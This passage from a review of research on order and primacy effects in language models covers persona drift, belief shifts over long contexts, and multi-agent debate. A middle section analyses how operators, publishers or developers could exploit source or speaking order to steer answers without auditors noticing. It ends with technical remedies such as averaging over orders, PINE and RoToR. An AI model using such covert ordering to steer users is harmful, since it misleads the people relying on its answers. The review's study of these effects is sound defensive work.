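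The paper also describes a short-context test that pushes the persona up and then down, but according to its limitations section, the downward half was not run. It withdraws an earlier claim that the model has two stable states. The long-conversation results don't depend on that test, but they come from small models, and the effect did not appear everywhere. No dependent state formed in real emotional-support conversations between people, because the supporters kept referring the other person to outside help.

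### Assigned personas that fade

Personas created only by a system prompt usually fade, even when the prompt stays in place. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, to seven models and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation at ten points, from before the first round to the end, and asked the same test questions at each point.

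As conversations went on, the models' assigned characters became less recognisable in knowledge, style and consistency, and the models' personality scores moved towards those of the same models with no character assigned. Word patterns that distinguished a character from the default assistant fell by 41% between the first and last rounds. Larger models kept their characters better, but theirs also faded. This fading could be beneficial. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about how to hurt someone at the start but refused it after 102 rounds.

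The persona faded faster when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character. It faded even though the character description came first, had the authority of a system prompt, and stayed within the model's context window throughout every conversation.

Current models show the same decline over much shorter conversations. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play students with ADHD who told a friend about their school day. Four judge models rated the symptoms visible in each block of four turns from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average fell from 27.5 in the first block to 7.6 in the last, after 28 turns. Some of the drop may reflect the subject matter, because a student who has described losing focus in class may move on to something else.

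The experiment also included a version of the late-framing test. In some conversations, the researchers repeated the whole persona description before three of the later replies and removed it after each one. The score rose by an average of 0.82 points across intervals with a repetition and fell by an average of 5.19 across intervals without one, although the second figure includes the steep decline at the beginning. So the early description was not enough to maintain the persona, but repeating it shortly before a reply had an immediate effect. This suggests a recency effect, though not conclusively, because the repetition also doubled the amount of text about the persona. A cleaner test would give some models the description only at the start and others only at the end.

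Chen argues that such results support a distinction between instructions, which fade, and a shared history, which persists. But the personas in these role-playing conversations faded even though the history was full of replies in character. Perhaps the model answers each practical question slightly less in character, and that answer then becomes part of the history it continues. Interview questions would interrupt this process, which fits the slower fading that Luz de Araujo and colleagues found in interviews.

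### The latest message and the kind of conversation

The default assistant is a persona, and models can drift away from it without being told to. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal states of three open-weight models when they acted as the ordinary assistant and when they played roles ranging from consultant to ghost. The difference between these states is a direction, the Assistant Axis, that measures how assistant-like each reply is.

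Other models played the users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users described emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. The meaning of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one.

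Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's persona depends mainly on the latest message, not on its earlier persona. If so, an early persona would have little lasting effect. However, a message from a therapy-like conversation also indicates what the rest of the conversation is about, so it can predict the persona even if the accumulated history is partly responsible. Giving the model the same message after different histories would separate the effect of the message from that of the history.

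In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep their cautious assistant style in long conversations. They collected 57 long sessions in which people had worked with coding agents, copied each session at several points, and asked the model in each copy questions such as which programming language it liked best. A model typically says it has no preferences in a new chat, but it may name Python after a long session. A judge scored replies from 0 to 3 for how well they kept to the cautious style, and the researchers compared each real session with meaningless filler of the same length and structure.

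On one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real text than after the filler. On the larger collection, the drift among recent models ranged from 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 to 0.01 for GPT-6. The drift was already present at the first measured point and did not grow afterwards, which might suggest that the opening determined it.

Any stretch of real work, in any order, seems to cause this drift, so the particular opening seems to have no special role. For Claude Sonnet 5, the drift averaged 0.165 points. In the controls, shuffling the session changed the result by only 0.018, and replacing it with an unrelated session changed it by 0.013. The evidence is weaker for Sonnet 5 than for models with larger drifts, because five judges disagreed about whether its average drift was even positive.

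The altered persona was also easy to correct. A reminder of about 78 tokens, placed after the session, raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91. Short exchanges on unrelated subjects, such as unit conversion, raised it to about 2, so any fresh, orderly exchange would have produced part of the gain. The reminder also included a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which nearly answers a question about its favourite language.

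The effect of this late correction was still at full strength after 20 further exchanges in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it lasted for about 100 messages in Sonnet 5. A persona can therefore persist without having come first.

### Views that change as text accumulates

Models' opinions also change in response to later text. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, had them debate or read at length, and then asked again. They also measured behaviour by giving models tasks in which each action implied a view. For example, a supporter of veganism might be expected to choose a vegan restaurant.

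The table shows the percentage of stated beliefs and behaviours that shifted. The debates were about moral dilemmas and safety and lasted ten rounds. The reading covered politics and was up to 80,000 words long.

| Model | Stated belief, after debate | Behaviour, after debate | Stated belief, after reading | Behaviour, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
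| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |

One-sided persuasion shifted even more of GPT-5's stated beliefs, 72.7%. Stated beliefs changed mostly in the first few rounds, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. After GPT-5 researched political subjects on its own, only 1.7% of its stated beliefs had shifted, compared with 9.9% of its behaviour. Asking a model whether its view has changed may therefore miss a change in its behaviour.

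These results are evidence against strong lock-in, where a model keeps its starting position whatever it reads later. But that position came from training, not from the opening of the conversation. The figures compare answers before and after the added text, so they don't show whether the first arguments had more influence than the last.

The effect of length also depended on the material. Longer reading from two conservative works generally produced larger shifts, while shifts from two progressive works usually appeared early. The works differ in many other ways, so the contrast is weak evidence about the effect of politics, but it does show that token count alone cannot predict how far a view will move.

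### Equilibria and attractors

Some researchers argue that drift in long conversations levels off instead of growing without limit. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured drift as the KL divergence between a model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for staying on task. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

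In one task, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while users asked for a chattier style and personal anecdotes. Over eight turns, the divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. The researchers fitted a line to these fluctuations:

change in divergence = *a* + *b* × current divergence

They took a negative *b* as evidence of a force that pulls the model back to an equilibrium at −*a*/*b*. With reminders of the task, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B.

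A negative *b* can also arise by chance. If each turn's divergence were an independent draw around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow an unusually high one, and *b* would be about −1. The fitted equilibrium would then be just the average, with no force returning the model to it. Without reminders, the estimates were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. One estimate with reminders, −2.44, would imply swings that grow by 44% each turn instead of settling. Each line apparently rests on only seven changes, so the exact values mean little.

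The absence of steady growth in divergence is still informative. Independent fluctuations would be evidence against lock-in, because a departure in one turn would not affect the next. But Dongre and colleagues measured divergence from another model, not from a persona, so it could stay the same if both models became more informal together.

An attractor is a state or set of states that a system reaches from many starting points. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style. When two copies of the same model debated, the conversations began in similar places but ended in different regions for different models. Claude Haiku, for instance, tended to comment on the conversation itself. The general pattern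 was the same when the models had a neutral role instead of an assigned side.

If these regions are real, the model influences where a conversation ends more than the opening does. But the paper's main score for separating them is weak evidence. The score is the average squared distance between two models' final replies, divided by the spread of one model's final replies, and the paper treats any value above 1 as separation. The distance already includes the spread within each model, so two models with equal spread would score 2 even if their final replies overlapped completely. Seven of the eight published scores lie between 1.50 and 2.39. The plotted paths move apart, and repeated runs of selected models ended in similar places, which is better evidence.

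A partner could also move a model away from its usual region. When different models debated, their final replies were 23.6% closer together on average than when each debated a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way towards its partner's usual region, and Claude Haiku only 27%. Most replies also moved in other directions, so the debates did more than average two styles.

Models also differed in how well they kept their assigned stances. On a five-point scale, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models often drifted towards neutral, and some GPT models told to oppose a claim became more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 remained strongly supportive, but this may reflect its default view rather than commitment to its assigned side, because it also leaned towards support when it was assigned no side.

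### Rank and position of instructions

A model that follows its system prompt over a later request may do so because the system prompt has more authority rather than because it came first, so this behavior is not evidence of primacy.

Ding and colleagues came close to separating the effects of position and rank by putting a reminder of the assistant's identity either in the system prompt or in a user turn after the coding session. The user turn ranks below the system prompt, but the reminder worked better there in all four Claude models tested.

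| Model | Score with reminder in system prompt | Score with reminder in late user turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.85 | 3.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.57 | 3.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.50 | 2.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.73 | 2.88 |

Rank and early position together did not outweigh the advantages of the late message. Besides being more recent, the late message included an example of the desired format and two scripted replies in which the assistant accepted the instructions. The example was probably not essential, because in a separate test at one point in the session, a late reminder without it still produced the maximum score in three of the four models.

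A fair test would change an instruction's position but not its authority, for instance by swapping the order of two conflicting instructions within one system prompt. Neither should be worded as an update or an exception, since that would be a separate reason to follow it.

### Loyalty to one of several principals

When an assistant acts on behalf of several people or organisations, known as its principals, a primacy effect could make it favour whichever instructed it first. Suppose two managers with equal authority share an assistant. Ana tells it to keep suppliers' quotes confidential, and Ben later tells it to share them. If a supplier then asks to see a competitor's quote, a primacy effect could lead the assistant to follow Ana's instruction and refuse.

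The two-by-two design for separating speaker from position also works here, with each manager giving each instruction in both orders. The final request should come from someone other than the managers, because a manager who made it would also be the last to speak. Ben's instruction is not evidence that Ana has changed her mind, so the usual reason for following a later instruction is weaker.

Suppose that, averaged over which manager gives which instruction, the assistant sides with Ana 70% of the time when Ana speaks first and 50% when Ana speaks second. The log-odds of siding with Ana are 0.85 and 0, so speaking first and being Ana each contribute 0.42 nats. Adding neutral turns before the supplier's request would show how long each effect lasts.

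None of these studies of long conversations gave a model two principals of equal standing and swapped their order. The closest tests were the bets between a user's two friends and the legal appeals, but the model judged between those parties and served neither. Chen added a third party with conflicting interests to a safety benchmark for personal assistants, but did not give the parties equal standing or swap their order. The share of safe answers fell from 0.91 to 0.86 in a DeepSeek model and from 1.00 to 0.99 in a Qwen model, and neither change was statistically significant.

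It is therefore still an open question whether a model stays loyal to the principal it heard from first. The success of late reminders gives some reason to expect the model to follow the later instruction, but those reminders restored the assistant's usual persona and did not involve a conflict between principals.

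## Whether someone can exploit order to influence a model

If a model gives extra weight to what it reads first, people with a stake in its answer have a reason to put their own text there. A drug company would want its favourable trial report ahead of a critical one, and a seller would want a shopping assistant to read its product page before a competitor's. The argument that primacy is an exploitable weakness has five premises:

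1. Changing the order changes the model's answer.
2. The direction of the change is predictable.
3. Someone with a stake in the answer controls the order.
4. The effect is large compared with other ways to influence the model.
5. Nobody notices.

Someone can exploit order to influence a model only if order has a predictable effect and a person with a stake in the outcome controls the order. A small effect would hardly be worth exploiting, and a visible one would give others a chance to stop the exploitation.

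### Rank and citations in AI search

AI search engines, such as ChatGPT with web search, retrieve web pages, place them in the model's context and write an answer that links to some of them. They link more often to pages near the top of the retrieved list. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) had GPT-5.4 search the web for 129 everyday questions. The model cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at the top of a list of five, and 42.8% of those that first appeared at the bottom.

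Search engines try to put the best pages first, so page quality may explain much of this gap. To isolate the effect of order, Selvam and Ghosh took 113 pairs of documents that came from the same search and supported the same fact. They swapped the two documents, kept the rest of the conversation fixed and had the model write its answer again. The model cited a document 7.9 percentage points more often when it came before the other, but this difference was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In 56 other pairs, the difference was zero, with an error range of 5.4 points either way.

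In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) gave two small models, one used by ChatGPT and one by Gemini, eight real web sources for each of 100 commercial questions and varied the order of the sources. GPT-5.4 nano cited the same source in 60% of answers when the source came first and 43% when it came last, so coming first doubled the odds of a citation. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite showed almost no effect, citing the source in 57% to 59% of answers in every position.

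Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, gave six models two product reviews with invented brand names and recorded which review each answer cited first. When the reviews were otherwise matched, the odds that an answer cited the first-listed review first were at least 1,795 to 1.

The number of sources an answer cites may explain much of the disagreement. Across all of Vishwakarma and colleagues' tests, about 86% of answers linked to only one page, so the model usually had to pick one of two similar reviews, and order could decide which. In Selvam and Ghosh's study, a typical answer contained 29 citations to six documents, so the model could cite both documents in a pair.

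### From credit to claims

The main objection to the first premise is that these experiments measure which page gets credit, and that can change without changing the answer. If two pages state the same fact, the answer is the same whichever one the model cites. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) separates how often a search platform selects a page from how much the page seems to influence the text of the answer. A model can link to a page that doesn't support its statement, or repeat something without citing a source. Chen and Koudas found that in 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question had not mentioned, no cited page named it either.

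The objection is much weaker when sources conflict. In Han and colleagues' health study, reversing the order of the two web pages changed some of the yes/no answers, so order affected the claim itself.

None of the three search experiments tested whether moving a page with a disputed claim up or down the list changed whether the answer endorsed the claim. Chen and Koudas came closest when they had models rank six brands from fixed descriptions. Reordering the descriptions changed the ranking more than rewording the question or adding or removing a product did. A recommendation is closer to an adopted claim than a link is, but this result doesn't show which position helped.

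### Whether the direction is predictable

An order effect is useful to a manipulator only if it favours a known position. In Suttle and Lillis's legal cases, reversing the order often changed GPT-5-nano's ruling, but the changes favoured the party presented first about as often as the party presented second, so a party that arranged to go first would have gained almost nothing.

The favoured position also differs between models and types of material. GPT-5.4 nano favours the first source, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite favours no position. Pictures and recordings usually have more influence when they come last. The favoured position may also depend on when the model receives the question.

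However, a manipulator needs to predict only one system, and only on average. Over the 100 questions, the first source had an advantage of 17.6 points in GPT-5.4 nano (error range 15.1 to 20.3). A company that used this model for similar questions could rely on that advantage until it changed models. It would still need to test its own material, because an apparent advantage can vanish with a different set of documents, even in the same model. In Selvam and Ghosh's first set, moving a document from one end of a list of five to the other seemed to raise its citation rate by 30 points, but this came from only ten pairs, and nine such pairs in their second set showed almost no effect.

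### Who controls the order

A publisher can influence its rank only indirectly. Chen and Koudas sent 651 questions about home internet to ChatGPT's model 13 times and recorded its searches. The model retrieved 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It turned each question into about four new searches every time, and two runs on the same day shared only 2.7% of their searches and 15% of their cited pages. A good position on Google didn't carry over to ChatGPT, since 97% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same searches.

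Consultants sell advice on how to earn citations from AI search, but much of it seems not to work. Chen and Koudas compared pages across websites and found that those with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations than those without one. The difference disappeared among pages of the same website, because popular websites use such blocks more often. Pages whose titles or paragraphs more closely matched the questions people ask did have more citations. But a page that ranks higher because it answers the question better deserves to, so this is hardly manipulation.

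Even a slight influence on rank may benefit a publisher over millions of answers, but most of that benefit would not come from the order in which the model reads the sources. ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those it ranked 11th to 20th. Its ranking still predicted citations when Chen and Koudas randomised the reading order, so reading order accounts for only part of the gap.

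The operator, the company that runs the service, can fix the order of documents in every conversation because its software assembles the context. It also has stronger ways to influence the model, such as writing the system prompt, leaving documents out or choosing another model, but those leave evidence. Reordering is harder to detect, because an auditor who checked which documents the model received would find both trial reports present and unaltered, whatever their order. An operator can also favour one side without meaning to, for example by always listing a business partner's pages first.

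Users control the order of whatever they paste into a conversation, but usually give it no thought. A doctor may paste a favourable trial report first because it was the first file in a folder. The answer can then be just as wrong as if someone had chosen the order to mislead the model. A user could also choose the order deliberately to get an answer that will persuade someone else.

### First speakers in groups of agents

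Developers sometimes have several models, called agents, discuss a question and vote on an answer. The developers then set the speaking order or choose whose answer the others read first. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of a small model answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again, for three rounds in total. Agents adopted the first-listed peer's answer 67% to 79% of the time on hard exam questions, depending on the model, and 23% to 67% of the time on mathematics problems.

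This looks like strong primacy, but peers appeared in order of their stated confidence, so the first-listed peer was also the most confident. This overlap probably matters less than it seems, because most agents claimed the maximum confidence of 100 in the first round, and ties left the order more or less arbitrary.

The majority view is a more serious confound. If nine in ten agents agree, an agent that always follows the majority will match the first peer 90% of the time, and the fifth or last peer just as often. In every test, agents adopted the majority answer more often than the first peer's, by 2.3 to 6.4 points. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude in one place that the majority rather than position drives adoption, but in another that the closeness of the two rates suggests a bias towards the first peer. Adoption rates for peers in other positions, or tests with the peers in random order,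 would help to distinguish the two explanations.

*When Order Matters* tests this more cleanly by having one strong model and two copies of a weaker one debate exam questions for four rounds, with the strong model speaking either first or last. The analysis covers questions on which the two models had disagreed when they answered alone and the group settled on one of their answers. The group chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Speaking first contributed 0.51 nats to the log-odds that the group would choose a model's answer, and being the stronger model contributed 0.87. The effect of order was smaller when the gap in ability was larger, and the group's overall accuracy changed by only 2.3 points.

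The first speaker's text appears at the top, and every later speaker also responds to it. The paper cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that changed only the order of viewpoints that agents had produced independently, and found that later ones had more influence. So the first speaker's advantage probably comes from shaping what the others say. Being outnumbered may also matter, since a strong model that speaks last faces two copies of the same weaker model, which may already agree with each other.

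Agents also seem easier to influence before they have given an answer. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. When the models gave their first verdicts simultaneously, GPT-4.1 later changed its verdict in at most 3.1% of disputes. When they answered in turn, with every order tested, GPT-4.1 tended to conform to the verdicts before its own. This difference is consistent with GPT-4.1 becoming committed to a verdict once it has given one. Claude conformed less, so speaking before it was less of an advantage.

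*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that agents ended debates with their initial answer 92% to 97% of the time. An agent would have little success swaying others by speaking first if they had all answered beforehand.

The advantage of speaking first can also fade during a debate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders of a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, the agents' attitudes leaned right in the early rounds when the Republican opened and left when the Democrat did. This difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. Someone who decides when such a debate ends may therefore have more influence than the opening speaker.

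### Order compared with other influences

The table compares order with another influence in the same experiment, which is fairer than comparing numbers from different ones.

| Experiment | Effect of order | Effect of another influence |
|---|---|---|
| Vishwakarma and colleagues: odds of the first citation, two reviews | 1,795 to more than 10,000 | Being on topic: 221 to more than 10,000. Clear layout: 0.8 to 1.7 |
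| Chen and Koudas: GPT-5.4 nano | 17.6 points, first against last | Brand name: 41 points |
| Chen and Koudas: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −0.4 points | Brand name: 18 points |
| Selvam and Ghosh: GPT-5.4 | 7.9 points, then 0 in new pairs | Headings and lists instead of prose: 4.5 points, not significant |
| *When Order Matters*: debates | 0.51 nats | Being the stronger model: 0.87 nats |

Order matters about as much as relevance only in the test with two matched reviews. The brand figures come from an experiment that showed identical product descriptions under different names, with a prompt stating that the names were random. GPT-5.4 nano still put the same description in its top three of five 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another. These figures compare the names at the two extremes and measure recommendations, not citations, so they may overstate how much more a name matters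 than a position.

Other influences often affect how models judge claims more than order does. In Naphade's tests, repetition had a larger effect than order, and in Fitch's, so did how a note was presented. A source's apparent credibility also strongly affects some models.

A weak influence can still decide a close case, and order costs an operator nothing to change.

### Whether anyone would notice

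It is hard to tell from a single answer whether order affected it, because neither the model's confidence nor its own account of what influenced it is a reliable guide. A swap test easily reveals the effect, but only someone who can reorder the sources can run one. Users can reorder documents they paste, but not the pages that a search engine retrieves for them.

Random variation in a model's answers also makes this kind of influence harder to detect. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated 120 answers without changing anything, whether the model cited a particular document changed 15% of the time. Around a citation rate of 50%, an investigator would need about 130 independent answers in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 17.6 percentage points, and about 630 to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 7.9 points.

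The same variation makes it hard for a publisher to learn whether a change in rank has worked. An operator can find out more easily by running thousands of tests with the exact order it wants.

### Where the argument holds

The argument is strongest for an operator whose model has a known position bias and must choose between closely matched options. A shopping assistant that recommends one of two similar products is an example. The user may lose little if the products are equally good, but the seller listed second loses sales. The operator would gain nothing from choosing the order if its model behaved as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did in the citation test.

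The argument that someone can exploit order to influence a model mostly fails for publishers, because they can't set the order and can barely observe it. Among agents, the argument is strongest for short debates in which models of similar ability speak in turn, and the developer is usually the one who could exploit the order. It is weaker when the agents answer before reading one another's answers.

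The argument is also weaker when the evidence clearly favours one side or the model weighs evidence consistently. In Igoe and colleagues' test, position barely moved the stated beliefs of GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, so it would change their answers only if those beliefs were close to evenly split.

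## How to reduce order effects, and what it costs

A remedy for order effects can change how the prompt presents the material, how the model processes it, what instructions the model receives, or whether the input identifies who holds each view. Several remedies remove the effect of order completely, but they can take more computing time, reduce accuracy, or make the model less responsive to good evidence.

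### Averaging over orders

The most direct remedy is to ask the same question in several orders and average the results. With *m* orders:

averaged log-odds = (log-odds in order 1 + … + log-odds in order *m*) / *m*

Suppose the doctor's evidence favours "yes" by 0.3 nats, and the model shifts 0.549 nats towards whichever report comes first. The log-odds of "yes" are then 0.849 (a probability of 0.70) with the favourable report first and −0.249 (a probability of 0.44) with it last. Averaging the two log-odds gives 0.3 nats, a probability of 0.57, whichever report the doctor pasted first.

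Averaging across the two orders recovers the model's underlying lean, which may be wrong. On the cholesterol question, Qwen3-8B gave nearly certain but opposite answers in the two orders. Its average lean was 2.28 nats towards the wrong answer, so averaging the log-odds would give the correct answer a probability of 9%. Averaging the two probabilities instead would give almost exactly 50%.

Covering every order takes two runs for two items, 24 for four and more than 3.6 million for ten. Rotating the list so that each item appears once in each position takes only four runs for four items and ten for ten, but most items keep the same neighbours, so some of the order effect can remain.

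In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter decision model, which returns option probabilities as Jev does, and tested eight kinds of remedy for order effects on it. On a four-option exam, the share of questions that the model got right in every order tested was 9.1 percentage points below its average accuracy. Averaging over four rotations of the options cut this gap to 2.5 points, and averaging over four random orders cut it to 4.3. With ten options, the gap was 17.1 points. Averaging over ten rotations cut it to 8.7, and averaging over only eight random orders cut it further, to 7.8.

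The table gives their averages over seven datasets, in percent and percentage points.

| Remedy | Average accuracy | Gap between average and worst case | Computing cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 10.4 | 1 run |
| Subtracting each position's usual advantage | 67.9 | 12.5 | 1 run |
| Four rounds of training on shuffled options | 67.7 | 9.5 | 1 run |
| Averaging over 2 random orders | 68.3 | 7.0 | 2 runs |
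| Averaging over 8 random orders | 68.7 | 3.5 | 8 runs |
| Shortlisting options, then averaging over rotations | 68.5 | 0 | 14 to 32 times the text |
| Processing each option without the question | 60.5 | 0 | About the same text |
| Tree attention, without retraining | 66.8 | 0 | 1 run |
| Tree attention, with training | 67.9 | 0 | 1 run |

Subtracting a position's usual advantage made the gap larger. This correction assumes that the model favours the same positions on every question, but most of the order effect varied by question, so the model's average preference for a position did little to predict any particular answer.

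Liu and colleagues also found that the gap grows with the number of options. OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy in the worst case with 4 options, but only 44.2% with 151. Part of this growth comes from the measure, because they tested as many orders as there were options and required a correct answer in every order. A model with an independent 99% chance of being right in each order would get all 4 orders right 96% of the time, but all 151 right only 22% of the time. This doesn't affect the comparison between remedies, because all the remedies had the same number of options within each dataset.

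### Random order and abstaining

An operator who can run the model only once per question can shuffle the documents for each user. Over many users, no seller or publisher then benefits from a known position. But each answer still depends on the shuffle. If 1,000 doctors asked about the drug in the example above, and the model always gave its more probable answer, about half would get "yes" and half "no". With averaging, all would get "yes", the answer that the evidence slightly favours.

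Sorting the documents alphabetically would make the answer repeatable, but the same document would come first every time. A publisher could choose a document's opening words so that it sorts first.

Another option is to run both orders and answer only when the two results match, which would have flagged the cholesterol question. In Han and colleagues' health study, this would have left 11.4% to 25.2% of questions unanswered, depending on the model. It would have left the median judge of lightly edited stories without an answer on 45% of the pairs where it had given clear verdicts. Matching answers can also be wrong, for example when a model has a strong but mistaken prior.

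### Position-invariant inference

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, changed the model's calculations instead of running it repeatedly. They identified the causal mask and the positional encodings as the only parts of a standard transformer that treat a document differently when it moves. Their method, PINE, needs no training, but someone has to mark which parts of the prompt are interchangeable documents. It then works as follows:

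1. Each document can attend to all the others, including those that come later. Within a document, words still attend only to earlier words, so sentences keep their meaning.
2. The method calculates how relevant the other documents are to the one that the model is processing. It uses attention scores without positional encodings and adjusts for length, so that long documents gain no advantage.
3. It assigns new positions. The document that the model is processing counts as the last one, and the most relevant of the others sits closest to it.
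4. It repeats these steps in every layer. For the words of the answer, it likewise places the most relevant document closest.

When a doctor pastes in two drug reports, the model processes each report as if the other came before it. When the model writes its answer, it treats the more relevant report as closer to the answer, regardless of which one the doctor pasted first.

The proof goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, each word's vector does not depend on where its document is. No later step uses the documents' original positions, so if the vectors entering a layer don't depend on document order, the vectors leaving it don't either. The answer therefore doesn't depend on document order.

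Wang and colleagues tested PINE on judges that had to pick the better of two responses. On reasoning problems, Llama-3-70B scored 78.9% with the responses in random order and 87.6% with PINE. This 8.7-point difference probably overstates PINE's benefit. With random order, the model should score about midway between its results when the better response is always first (87.8%) and always second (80.3%), but 78.9% is below both. Compared with the midpoint, PINE's gain is about 3.5 points. The same comparison reduces the reported gain for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 from 8.1 points to almost zero.

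PINE raised Llama-3-70B's average accuracy in answering questions from retrieved documents by 1.2 points with 10 documents, but lowered it by 2.0 points with 20. PINE took about twice as long as ordinary inference when judging pairs and eight times as long with 20 documents, though the researchers had not optimised their code.

Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found in *RoToR* that PINE's proven order invariance does not fully hold in practice. Computers store the relevance scores with limited precision, so different documents can have the same score, and the original order can then affect the result. With 30 documents, there were only 17.3 distinct scores on average. This may explain why PINE made a small Llama model 5.9 to 8.2 points less consistent across orders in *Towards Order Fairness* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A truly invariant method could not reduce consistency. PINE also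 lowered the model's accuracy by 5.3 to 7.4 points.

RoToR replaces the relevance scores with one fixed order, such as alphabetical order, which it treats as a circle. Each document still counts as last when the model processes it, and the others keep their order around the circle. With 30 documents, RoToR took 43% less time than PINE. Depending on where the useful document was, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 59.0% to 59.5% with RoToR and from 51.5% to 55.6% without modification.

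RoToR made Qwen1.5-7B less sensitive to document order but lowered its highest accuracy. Without RoToR, accuracy was 73.1% when the useful document came first and at most 58.6% when it came elsewhere. With RoToR, accuracy was between 57.0% and 62.8%, so a company that already puts the best document first would lose accuracy by using it. RoToR also keeps the documents in a fixed alphabetical order when the model writes its answer, so a document's place in that order could still affect the answer.

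The order of some lists also matters to their meaning. For example, the exam option "None of the above" only makes sense after the others. On general exam questions, RoToR lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy from 65.5% to 62.8%. Yoon and colleagues therefore added a rule that chooses between the original model's answer and RoToR's based on their confidence. This raised accuracy to 65.7% but brought back the order effect. Reversing the options lowered accuracy by 3.4 points with the rule, 0.6 points with RoToR alone, and 3.5 points in the original model.

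A simpler design prevents the documents from attending to one another and gives them all the same position. Tree attention, the most successful method in Liu and colleagues' comparison, treats answer options this way. Each option can attend to the question but not to the other options, and the model combines them only in the final step. In Yoon and colleagues' test with 10 documents, two methods of this kind reduced Llama's accuracy from more than 50%, one to about 12% and the other to 42.5%. The design seems to suit short options better than documents, which the model may need to relate to one another before it writes.

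### Training on shuffled inputs

Training can teach a model to ignore order, but it may also teach it to repeat the same mistake. Chu and colleagues trained three small models on examples in eight different orders and compared them with models trained on each example in only one order. The tasks were mathematics, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and answering questions from documents. Consistency, the share of orders that produced a model's most common answer, rose in 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, but accuracy fell in 14. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen-2.5-3B's consistency rose from 78.0% to 83.2%, while its accuracy fell from 28.3% to 18.8%.

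They then used reinforcement learning, which has the model produce answers and strengthens those that score well. Each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0. A group consists of the answers to one question in its different orders, and the training signal for an answer is:

signal = α × (group average − overall average) + (1 − α) × (answer's score − group average)

The first term is meant to reward groups that are correct in many orders. But the researchers set α to 0.5, so the group average cancels out and leaves half the difference between the answer's score and the overall average. In effect, they rewarded correct answers to shuffled questions, with no separate reward for stability. This still worked better than the ordinary training on shuffled examples. Accuracy rose in all 15 combinations and consistency in 14, though the gain in consistency was usually less than one point.

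Liu and colleagues found a similarly small benefit from shuffling. Four rounds of training on newly shuffled options reduced the gap from 10.4 points to 9.5, while four rounds in a fixed order widened it to 14.2. Shuffling therefore mainly offset the harm from repeated training. Accuracy on question types not in the training data fell from 59.5% to 57.1%.

A more direct approach is to penalise a model when its output changes with the order of its input. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) studied models that score several documents at once and keep those above a threshold. Five trained models ranked documents almost equally well, but when the researchers reordered the documents, the sets each model kept overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. No change to the prompt solved the problem, but penalising changes in a document's score between orders made the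 decisions more stable without making the rankings worse.

Training may not be able to guarantee that a standard model gives the same answer whatever the order of its inputs. A model could do so by learning to restore any shuffled list to one standard order, but *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) argues that such models can't learn this. That argument doesn't rule out other ways of learning to ignore order.

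### Instructions, reasoning and sorting

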